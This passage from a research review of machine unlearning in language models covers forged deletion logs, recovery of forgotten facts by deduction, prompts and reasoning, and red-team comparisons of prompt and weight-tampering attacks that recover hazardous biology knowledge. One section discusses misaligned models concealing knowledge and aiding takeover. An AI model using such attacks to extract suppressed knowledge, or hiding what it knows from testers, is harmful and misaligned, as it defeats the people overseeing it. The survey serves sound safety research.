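A chat service that returns only text reveals much less, but earlier work on classifiers shows that hiding the scores isn't always enough. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an attack by Lu and colleagues that needs only each model's final label. The attacker slightly alters an input and watches where the two models begin to disagree. Comparing versions of a busy commercial service should also be harder than comparing the models in these experiments, because the provider changes the service for many reasons besides deletion.

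In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) think that unlearning private data may be moot once the original weights are public, since nobody can withdraw them. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that releasing a second version could even make matters worse. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues see more point in updating a public model to remove harmful knowledge, because companies that build products on it have their own reasons to switch to a safer version. That helps those companies' users but doesn't stop an attacker who kept the old weights.

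Comparing two versions of a model can also affect people who never asked for deletion. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite work in which access to both versions made it easier to tell whether retained data had been used in training.

### When the developer is the one under suspicion

The developer, treated so far as the defender, may itself need watching when it tells a regulator or a patient that it has deleted some data. Retraining costs money and can make a model worse, so a company has reasons to pretend it has deleted the data. It also has every file an insider could want. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, assumes a provider that can alter training data, rewrite logs, and fine-tune the final model to pass a test.

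Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model's final weights can never prove that data was deleted, because different data can produce the same model. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, the finished castle doesn't show whose were used.

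A company might offer its training log instead, which records the weights at each step and the small batch of examples that produced the next step. This doesn't settle the matter either. Each step depends on the average effect of its batch. If two examples would move a weight by 3 and 5, the step moves it by 4, but so does a batch whose examples would move it by 2 and 6. A dishonest company can look for a substitute batch $\tilde d_t$ that leaves out the deleted data and satisfies

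$$\left\lVert \theta_t-g(\theta_{t-1},\tilde d_t)\right\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the recorded model after step $t$ and $g$ is the training rule. The tolerance $\epsilon$ has to be above zero because different computers give slightly different results. By replacing every batch that contained the data, the company gets a log that passes inspection without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and conclude that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model.

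Thudi and colleagues showed that a model's weights can't prove a deletion, but they can still disprove one if the model recites a patient's full record, because it is implausible that other data produced those weights. Forging should also be harder for a rare fact, such as a phone number, because the company would need other examples with almost the same effect on billions of weights. Their demonstrations of forging used standard models and datasets, not the large language models now in use.

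Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, consider the original forging strategy unrealistic but reach an equally pessimistic conclusion. In one of their attacks, the company actually retrains without the deleted data, substituting the most similar remaining example of the same class whenever the original training would have used a deleted one. Every step in the log is genuine, so the log passes even at zero tolerance. The auditor can confirm that the deleted examples are absent, but not that the company chose the others at random.

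This trick preserves the general influence of the deleted data, which may suit a company that cares about accuracy. It should be much less useful for retaining a specific private fact. No similar patient record contains Maria Lopez's phone number, so a model retrained on substitutes wouldn't learn it. A forged log for a model that nobody retrained is a greater danger to private facts.

The person who supplied the data can also test the model directly, for example by planting examples with deliberately wrong labels, asking for their deletion, and checking whether the model still gives those labels. Du and colleagues used mislabelled texts to audit language models and found that ordinary tests were too easy to pass. After OPT-1.3b had unlearned texts through gradient ascent, a standard test that allowed one false alarm in a thousand detected 1.6% of the deleted texts, but it detected 17.2%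 when the texts were mislabelled.

A dishonest company can defeat such a test if it knows what the person will check. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) assumes the company knows this, because the deletion request names the examples. The company can then train the model to fail on those examples and keep the rest of what it learned from the person's data. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes that the person get help from a trusted third party with access to the trained model. That makes the checking more thorough, but an auditor who receives the model both before and after the deletion can also run the two-model attacks described above, and the developer has to account for another copy of the original model outside the company.

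Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of proof. One runs the unlearning on trusted hardware, which is built so that its owner can't secretly change the calculation. The other uses cryptography to show that each step followed the stated rule. Neither shows how the company chose its batches unless the proof also covers that choice. Both are best suited to retraining, which is the most expensive unlearning method for large language models.

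Even a perfect proof of retraining would show only that the company produced a clean model, not that nobody kept the old checkpoint on another disk. A regulator who wants assurance that no copy remains has to rely on inspections, access logs, employee testimony, and penalties for lying.

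## Can the unlearned model recover the knowledge by its own reasoning?

Even if a developer destroys every old checkpoint, the unlearned model could still produce a fact it was supposed to forget by working it out while answering an ordinary question. This can happen without an attack, and the person asking may not know that the developer removed anything.

The unlearned model belongs on a list of attackers because it has resources that an attacker could use to recover the knowledge. It keeps everything that unlearning did not affect, can use whatever is in the prompt, can reason at length before it answers, and often has tools such as web search. Developers may also train it further on new documents. Calling the model an attacker describes its access and implies no motive, although a model with harmful goals of its own would be an attacker in the full sense.

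An unlearned model can still produce the forgotten knowledge in four ways. It may deduce a forgotten fact from related facts it kept, or infer it during training from hints scattered across many documents. It may read the fact in a prompt or a search result. Unlearning may also have changed only the model's final answers, so that the fact still appears in the reasoning before them.

### Deducing a fact from what remains

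Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, an example from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. After unlearning, the model no longer gives this answer. But it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, which together suggest that Wyatt is Camila's child. (He could be a stepson, but a good guess may be all it takes to harm someone's privacy.)

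Wu, Yadav and colleagues use the term deep unlearning for a stricter goal, under which the target must not follow from anything the model kept. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $R$ a set of rules such as "the child of your husband is your child". If $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ contains everything that follows from the remaining facts, then deep unlearning of a fact $k$ means

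$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R).$$

This is demanding even for one small family. The model may also know that Xavier's wife is Camila and that Xavier's child is Wyatt. It can then deduce the target from either statement about the marriage combined with either statement about the father, so there are four deductions to block. The developer has to remove the target and either both statements about the marriage or both statements about the father. Each of these sets of three facts is minimal, because putting any one fact back lets the model recover the target.

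Their main measure, recall, is the largest share of any minimal set $U^*$ that a method removed:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

A method that removes the target and only one statement about the father has a recall of two thirds. The deduction still works because the other statement is still there. In general, any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from what remains in the model.

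Wu, Yadav and colleagues tested existing methods by fine-tuning four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then trying to make them forget a single relationship. They repeated this for 55 relationships. No method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, keeping 77% of them at that recall. That is a large loss for forgetting one fact, and a model can still deduce the fact at a recall of 0.8. The methods damaged other family relationships much more than birthplaces and jobs.

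A program applied 48 fixed rules to find what followed from the remaining facts, so no language model did any reasoning. The experiment shows that a forgotten fact often remains deducible, but it didn't measure how often a model would deduce it. The models are also old, and the largest had eight billion parameters.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested real facts about people, places and companies, where strict rules seldom apply, instead of invented families. They unlearned 200 facts from each of two models, then asked each model about related facts and kept those it was confident of. A stronger model from OpenAI rated how well these facts supported the unlearned one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Counting the related facts lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them. In one setting, the score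 for NPO on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.389 to 0.244. A score of 1 would mean that unlearning had made the target impossible to infer.

Such inferences can be loose. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still connected the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, and from this the judge inferred that the firm created the building. But architects can work for a property company without having designed every building it owns. The judge may also have had the answer already, although Wei and colleagues read its reasoning on 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. Its ratings also agreed closely with those of three doctoral students. The judge made the inferences, not the unlearned model, so the scores describe what a capable reader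 could conclude from the model's answers.

### Removing the premises as well

If a fact follows from others, a developer can unlearn some of those too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this on two much newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using relationships among the characters in the *Harry Potter* books. Their method searches the original model for chains of facts that lead to the target, discards those that don't support it, and looks for the cheapest way to break the rest. It chooses the set $C$ that minimises

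$$\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$ and $C$ must contain at least one fact from every chain. Suppose the model holds the two statements about Camila's marriage with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and the two about Wyatt's father with 0.6 and 0.5. Removing the marriage costs 1.7 and removing the father 1.1, so the method removes the father. The idea is that the model loses least if it gives up what it was least sure of.

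The chains are hard to find because a model's answer to a question about a character contains only some of the relevant information stored in the model. Wang and colleagues also searched the model's middle layers and decoded names that never appeared in its answer. On Gemma, this raised the share of targets for which they found at least one chain from 76% to 93%.

The table shows their results with NPO. The chain score is 1 when the model has lost a link in every chain that supports a target, and 0 when it retains every chain as strongly as before. The next column gives the share of unchanged answers about neighbouring facts, and the last gives the score on a general reasoning test.

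| Model | What the developer unlearned | Chain score | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and every supporting fact found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |
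| Gemma4-31B | Targets and every supporting fact found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing every supporting fact gave Gemma a perfect chain score only because it made the model useless. Removing just the smallest set of facts that should break the chains avoided this collapse but left many chains usable. This smaller removal worked better on Qwen, but it also damaged more neighbouring facts. Unlearning the targets alone had already broken most of Qwen's chains, probably because training a model to forget one relationship also disturbs similar ones.

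Even the score of 0.926 can overstate how well the method prevents recovery, because it averages over all the chains for each target, and a model needs only one. If nine of ten chains are broken, the score is 0.9, but the model can still deduce the target from the tenth. The method's chain score also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.729 for 200, averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets.

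A direct test of this route would have the unlearned model do the deduction itself. The tester would ask for the target without supplying any of the premises, once with reasoning switched off and once with plenty of time to reason. None of the three studies did this; they measured whether the model still had the premises.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A model can also learn a fact that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". In one case the unknown place was Paris. A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, puts the place somewhere on a large circle. A second distance generally leaves two points, and a third picks one of them, so locating the city requires combining several examples.

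The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over five unknown places. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which number belonged to which city, would be right about 20% of the time. The fine-tuned models could also answer questions about the country and its food, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

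Other tasks required the models to combine even more evidence. In one, they learned from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could use the probabilities a fine-tuned model gave to each answer to tell which coin it had been trained on. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when they put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, so the models probably drew their conclusions during training and stored them in the weights.

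Deleting every document that states a fact may not remove the fact from a model, because the model may infer it from hints in other documents. For example, a filter that searches for a city's name will not flag a list of distances that could reveal which city it is. The hints can also arrive later, when a developer updates an unlearned model with new data. Deeb and Roger excluded this possibility from their retraining test by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, but real-world facts are rarely so independent.

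A developer can test whether an unlearned model retains traces of a forgotten fact by training it on documents that hint at the fact without stating it, and giving the same training to a reference model that never learned the fact. If both models learn the fact equally well, the hints were enough to infer it. If the unlearned model learns it from far fewer documents, it had retained some of the knowledge.

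Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 would infer knowledge from scattered hints in cases that matter for safety. Their models saw about 5,000 examples for each unknown city in a purpose-built dataset, while hints in ordinary training data are scattered among huge amounts of unrelated text. The models also did poorly on the harder tasks. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now far behind the best available. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of inference happens, but it is a poor guide to how far current models can take it.

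### Getting the knowledge back from the prompt or a tool

*Deep Ignorance*, which tested models trained on filtered data, found that they could answer questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that this problem is general. They coined the word "ununlearning" for bringing removed knowledge back through the prompt. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the questions it should no longer be able to answer, ununlearning succeeds when

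$$M(\hat X)\approx\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X).$$

In their main example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe zebras. A user can therefore ask about tigers again by describing a big striped cat under any name.

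The same argument applies to a model that never saw a tiger in its training data, so exact unlearning doesn't help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a use altogether also needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs, and they expect those filters to have limits too. They report no experiments, and they limit their argument to content that a developer wants to prohibit, excluding personal data.

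How much the argument matters depends on who supplies the missing piece. Someone who describes a tiger to the model already knows what a tiger is, and gains only what the model can add. That may be little if the prompt contains the answer, but a lot if the model works out a long procedure from a definition in the prompt. If the model has a search tool, the user no longer has to know the missing piece. The model may find the definition and apply it in response to one simple question.

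A hospital might remove a patient's record from a model's weights after a deletion request but leave it in the database that the model searches. Even if the unlearning were perfect, the model would still retrieve the record when asked about the patient. Deleting the record from the database as well would solve this, and is easier than unlearning.

A test of this route has to use the documents and tools that the model will have in practice. Comparing the unlearned model with a reference model is less informative here, since both can read the documents. For hazardous knowledge, it is more useful to compare people who have the documents and the model with people who have only the documents, because the difference measures what the model contributes.

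### Facts that remain in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Given a question $x$, the model first produces reasoning $z$ with probability $\pi(z|x)$ and then an answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y|x,z)$. Unlearning methods designed for older models train on question-answer pairs and may leave the reasoning unchanged. A developer can make the forgotten answer very unlikely by changing only the second step. The model might then recall an author's birthplace correctly in its reasoning and finish by saying that it doesn't know.

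*R-TOFU* (2025), a version of the TOFU benchmark for reasoning models, found this kind of leakage in models whose unlearning covered only final answers. Such a model would pass a test that scores only the final answer.

Providers can hide a model's reasoning from chat users, so a claim of unlearning might still hold if it covers only what those users see. Anyone who has the weights can read all of the reasoning. Hiding it is also not enough when the model can take actions, because a fact that appears only in the reasoning can still determine what the model searches for or which program it runs. A proper test therefore scores the reasoning and any actions along with the answer.

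The developer can extend unlearning to the reasoning text, but that brings back the difficulty with deductions. A model that states the birthplace in the first line of its reasoning has probably remembered it, while one that lists several related facts and then draws a conclusion may have worked it out. Training against a deduced conclusion would leave the premises in place, so the model could reach it again in other words.

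### Leftover knowledge or a fresh deduction?

The reference model separates the two. For the Flores family, this would be a model that learned every fact except that Wyatt is Camila's child. Those facts include who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, so the model may well infer that Wyatt is her child.

Suppose a researcher tests many such families and gives both models time to reason. The unlearned model finds 80% of the forgotten relationships and the reference model finds 75%, so excess recovery is 5 percentage points. Almost everything the unlearned model found could be deduced, and the unlearning worked about as well as leaving the facts out of the training data would have. If the reference model had found only 10%, the excess would be 70 points, and most of the knowledge would have remained in the model after unlearning.

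As with TOFU, this comparison is practical because the facts are invented, but no such reference model exists for real facts from a model's original training. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of question, in which the forgotten fact is an unstated step toward the answer. For example, they might make a model forget that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, then ask it on which continent he held citizenship. A model that can't name the country but answers "Europe" may still be using the forgotten fact, or it may have guessed from the name. Only a reference model could rule out guessing.

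One study compared three models' accuracy on six kinds of question before and after unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions, but by only 31% on questions that required eliminating alternatives and 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from something that was not the case. Testing only direct questions would therefore have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

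But the pattern reversed for other models and methods. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B lowered accuracy by 29% on direct questions and 84% on backward ones. In a few cases, accuracy rose after unlearning. The measure also does not correct for guessing, which may be easier for some kinds of question than for others. The results support using several kinds of question, but they do not show which kind reveals the most.

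If the reference model can deduce a fact, a model can still deduce it even after exact unlearning. The developer has only a few ways to go beyond exact unlearning, and each has a drawback.

| Route | What the reference model does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from retained facts | Makes the same deduction | Removing premises, or the ability to combine them |
| Hints in training data | Draws the same inference | Removing the hints too |
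| Prompt or search tool | Reads the same text | Control over documents, tools and replies |
| Leftovers in the reasoning | Has nothing to leak, though it may deduce the fact | Unlearning that covers the reasoning |

Removing the premises means choosing a larger forget set, and the model then also loses the facts about Xavier for every other answer that depends on them. For hazardous knowledge, the premises include ordinary chemistry and biology. The ability to combine them is even harder to give up, because the model uses it for every other subject. A developer can also train the model to avoid a particular conclusion, but this suppresses that conclusion rather than removing it, and the other classes of attacker have ways around suppression.

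Whether a model can deduce an unlearned fact depends on the kind of fact. It cannot deduce a phone number from a person's job and birthplace, but it can deduce a family relationship from a few others, and it may be able to work out a laboratory procedure from textbook knowledge with enough reasoning. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. They warn that removing one chemical synthesis could lead a model to devise another route to harmful substances, using other materials.

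### Removing what a misaligned model could use

In the cases so far, the model has not been trying to recover the knowledge. AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Fabien Roger argues that developers should consider removing information that such a model could use against them.

Roger distinguishes information by how hard it is to rediscover. Some information would take a model a very long time to work out from scratch, however well it reasons, so he argues that removing it from the first very powerful systems would probably make a takeover less likely. A model could work out other information with enough thought. Roger thinks removing that information would still help, because current models do much of their thinking in writing, and developers who read it could notice a model working the information out.

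He also sees an advantage in developers being able to check whether the removal worked. A misaligned model might conceal knowledge when asked about it, but the retraining test should still expose it. Most other ways of limiting what a model can draw on are harder to evaluate.

Barez and colleagues suggest also using unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of who made it and how developers train and deploy it. Models have shown some of this knowledge, and a misaligned model could exploit it. Unlearning it might prevent that, or reveal how the model behaves without it. But a model can learn much about its situation from its instructions and tools, so it may regain this knowledge from the first prompt.

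The same reply applies to Roger's proposal. A capable model may work out what the developer removed, and a model with internet access may look it up. Roger accepts much of this. He thinks that some abilities can't be removed robustly, that there will be more of them as models improve, and that his proposal would not protect anyone from a system far more intelligent than people. He expects the approach to help earlier, when models first become very dangerous and very useful, especially if they get there without a radical change in how developers build them.

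His optimism about skills is more open to question. He suggests that a developer could remove many of them by removing the information they depend on. Writing programs in Python, for example, requires knowing its syntax, which is partly arbitrary and so hard to deduce. Removing that information should work for a model with no access to documentation, but a model that can search the web could look up the syntax in the manual.

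The case for removal is therefore strongest for arbitrary details that a model cannot look up, and weakest for conclusions that follow from general science. None of the experiments on deduction tested how much an unlearned model could recover with search tools and plenty of time, so it is still unknown how much removal would help in a realistic deployment.

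## Does resisting a stronger attacker prove resistance to a weaker one?

Someone who holds a model's weights can send it any prompt that a chat user can. A developer might therefore hope that if one attack on the weights recovers little unlearned knowledge, chat users would recover little too. Engineers reason this way when they design a building to hold several times the load they expect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing language models with a similar safety margin and measure how far the results of one kind of attack carry over to another.

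### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Eight unlearning methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology, using 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. Eight versions of the model were saved at even intervals during each training run, and a published TAR model brought the total to 65.

Five attacks changed only the input. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for a string that makes the model answer, and BEAST searches using the model's token probabilities. In an adapted form of PAIR, a second language model writes a suffix and revises it based on how well it worked. The researchers wrote the fifth by hand. The other six tampered with the model. One adjusted the input embeddings, one adjusted the activations in an early layer, and one pruned 15% of the weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text (the "benign" version)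 and two on biology papers. Of those two, one used LoRA and the other changed all the weights.

Each attack had to use the same string, or the same change to the model, for every question, so that it could not supply the answer to a particular question.

For each method, the table shows the version that best balances forgetting and general ability. The first three columns give accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Fluency is a score from 0 to 1 for written answers to open questions.

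| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
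| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J, which alters activations by projection | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

TAR was the most resistant method, but the model trained with it could barely write a coherent answer. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability.

Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps, so some of the results may come from longer attacks. Even their shortest run, a single step on 64 passages from the retain set, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The retain set contains no hazardous biology, and one step would teach a model very little, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the models.

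Fine-tuning also took less compute, needing only 1 to 16 forward and backward passes through the model, while GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes.

### What a "conservative estimate" is

An estimate is conservative if it errs on the side of danger. For a model $M$, let $p(M)$ be the rise in accuracy from the best of the five prompt attacks, and $f(M)$ the rise from the better of the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers. Fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate when

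$$f(M)\ge p(M).$$

This held for 64 of the 65 models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found the same order on TOFU, where relearning did much more damage than prompts.

The figure of 64 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models descend from one Llama model and most come in groups of eight from the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, because Che and colleagues generally report the average result of GCG and AutoPrompt instead of the best one, and because a real chat user can write a different prompt for each question.

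The estimate is also very loose. The PB&J model's score reached 32% with prompts and 64% with tampering. A provider who judged hosted models by their tampering scores would reject every usable model in the table, including several from which prompts recovered almost nothing. A low score after fine-tuning would be reassuring, but only TAR came close to achieving one.

A high estimate also can't be used to tell which models are weakest against prompts. Che and colleagues separately checked which attacks tend to succeed on the same models. Success was closely correlated among the prompt attacks, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Pruning, benign fine-tuning, and attacks on embeddings and activations also tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers, which recovered the most knowledge, didn't follow this pattern.

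Using some tampering attacks in a set of four predictor attacks raised the correlation with the worst prompt result from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not improve predictions of the average prompt result.

### Where the estimate failed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied a private prompt attack for the study. The defending researchers did not know how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the exceptions rose from one to five. The correlations also weakened, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still had some predictive value. This comparison is more relevant because developers worry most about unpublished attacks.

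The original model was another exception. As the table shows, prompts raised its accuracy by five points and tampering raised it by one. Che and colleagues found a further limit with nine models that had been through refusal training, or had lost it, but had not been through unlearning. On these models, Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, generally did as well as fine-tuning or better. Che and colleagues had also hoped that tampering on WMDP would help them learn about a different biology test from the institute, but its success told them little about that test once they had allowed for each model's ordinary WMDP score.

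*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compares an enhanced version of GCG, which needs the model's weights, with two attacks that use only conversation. GCG was usually much more effective. On a Llama model unlearned with OrthoGrad, a variant of gradient ascent designed to preserve the knowledge the model should keep, GCG raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 27% to 62%, while accuracy under both conversational attacks was 25%. But on a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM, one of the conversational attacks reached 54% and GCG only 49%.

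The oddest result comes from a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO, which answered 46% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but only 41% under GCG and even fewer under the other two attacks. A developer who looked only at the attack results would have underestimated how many correct answers an ordinary user could get.

### A search that breeds prompts

*REBEL* seems to contradict the idea of a conservative estimate, because it reports that standard measures of forgetting, including relearning, can understate what prompts recover. Its attack is an evolutionary search in which one language model writes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores how much of the hidden answer each reply contains. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and varies them again.

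The search first tries 1,500 prompt variants, then 80 variants of each of the best 20, then runs three smaller rounds, for a maximum of 4,220 prompts per question. It stops as soon as a prompt succeeds. On WMDP, the search needs no judge because it reads the probabilities the model gives to the four options and counts a prompt as successful when the correct option has the highest probability.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each approach succeeded. The TOFU figures come from asking a small Llama model 400 questions, and the WMDP figures come from asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 biology questions. The last two methods teach a model to say that it doesn't know, one using preferences between answers and the other using ordinary training.

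| Method | TOFU, asked once | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, asked once | WMDP, 1,000 samples | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| "Don't know", by preference | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| "Don't know", by ordinary training | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |

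To compare prompts with relearning, *REBEL* fine-tuned the NPO and SimNPO models from the WMDP experiment on a small amount of forgotten data for 1,000 steps. Both models regained accuracy along similar curves, but the prompt search succeeded on 60% of the questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO leaked more, although the two methods had broadly similar scores on the usual measures of forgetting. The paper concludes that resistance to adaptive prompts is separate from the properties people usually measure. That is a large conclusion to draw from two methods, and the relearning curves cover only one benchmark.

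#### Does the search find knowledge or supply it?

The model that writes the prompts is given the hidden answer. Its instructions for TOFU forbid it to reveal the answer, but it sometimes does. In one example in the paper, the question is where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up and how that shaped her writing. The prompts that raised the score mention her childhood in Karachi, which is half of the answer. The fact had leaked earlier, when the unlearned model named Karachi in reply to the plain question and the judge failed to count it, but the later "success" is not evidence that anything more leaked.

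On WMDP, the instructions sometimes call for keywords unique to the correct answer. Some of the successful variants also change the meaning of the question. In one, the question of whether a laboratory robot could do a certain job becomes whether it could do so without exception, and this change itself may lead the model to choose another option.

Diamant and colleagues had tried PAIR, a similar method, but dropped it because they could catch prompts that stated the answer outright but not those that hinted at it. It is cleaner to develop an attack on some of the forgotten questions and test it on others. Che and colleagues did this for their prompt attacks, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that also take images, does it for one of its image attacks.

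Multiple choice adds another problem. A model that knows nothing and picks a fresh option at random each time will hit the right one within ten tries with probability

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 94\%.$$

Real models don't choose an answer independently on each attempt, and rewording the prompt changes some models' answers more than others'. The gap between 60% and 33% may therefore partly reflect that the NPO model's answers change more easily. *REBEL* has no reference model, which would have helped to check this. Its TOFU results are better evidence, since few models would guess the right fact about a fictional author unless the prompt revealed it.

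Chat users can't run this search unless they already have the answer. But if the search finds a prompt that contains no part of the answer, that prompt still counts against a claim that the model resists chat users.

### The best possible attack and the best one tried

The findings of *REBEL* and of Che and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Che and colleagues compare how much two kinds of attack recover from the same model, while *REBEL* compares which of two models leaks more. *REBEL* doesn't show that prompts recover more than relearning does. Its percentages count a question as soon as any one of thousands of prompts works, so they can't be compared with accuracy under a single universal attack. The two papers largely agree on ranking, since in both, fine-tuning on forgotten or closely related material poorly predicted the results of prompt attacks.

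In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that resistance to GCG correlated more with resistance to relearning on the forget set than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Che and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on unrelated text was the better predictor of resistance to prompt attacks. The studies differ in their methods, unrelated data and prompt attacks, and any of these could explain the reversal. Until someone finds a stable pattern, no single fine-tuning run can replace tests with prompts.

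The formal ordering of the classes doesn't supply the missing link either. It says that the best possible attack by a weight holder recovers at least as much as the best possible attack by a chat user, or $E^*_{\text{chat}}\le E^*_{\text{weights}}$. A test covers only a limited set $T$ of attacks, and finds

$$\hat E_{\text{weights}}=\max_{a\in T}E(a)\le E^*_{\text{weights}}.$$

$\hat E_{\text{weights}}$ and $E^*_{\text{chat}}$ have the same upper bound, but the two inequalities don't determine which is higher. If fine-tuning recovers 3 points and someone later finds a prompt that recovers 20, the ordering still holds, because a weight holder could have used that prompt too. The best weight-level attack therefore recovers at least 20 points, and the test missed it. The one exception in 65 and the five against the institute's attack are also cases where the test missed a better weight-level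 attack.

For example, an early version of TAR seemed to withstand fine-tuning, yet Qi and colleagues recovered some of the unlearned knowledge just by using the usual chat format. A fine-tuning attack can fail because it breaks the model, whereas a prompt changes no weights.

Some weight-level attacks are weak. When Fan and colleagues rounded an NPO model's weights to 4 bits, its accuracy on WMDP stayed at 28%. Diamant and colleagues raised another NPO model's accuracy from 29% to 54% with a string of tokens. Rounding can work elsewhere, and it raised an NPO model's score on forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3. But a developer who had tried only rounding on WMDP would not have known whether the model could resist attacks through prompts.

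Even a strong attack can fail with the wrong settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned a range of unlearned models on biology text and found that none prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. Prompt attacks have the same weakness, since plain GCG seemed ineffective against RMU until Łucki and colleagues improved it.

A successful attack on a model's weights doesn't establish whether the model resists chat users either. A search that needs the weights recovered 62% from the OrthoGrad model, while conversation recovered 25%. A developer who wants one test to cover both classes has to include prompt attacks, with a separate budget for tuning each kind of attack.

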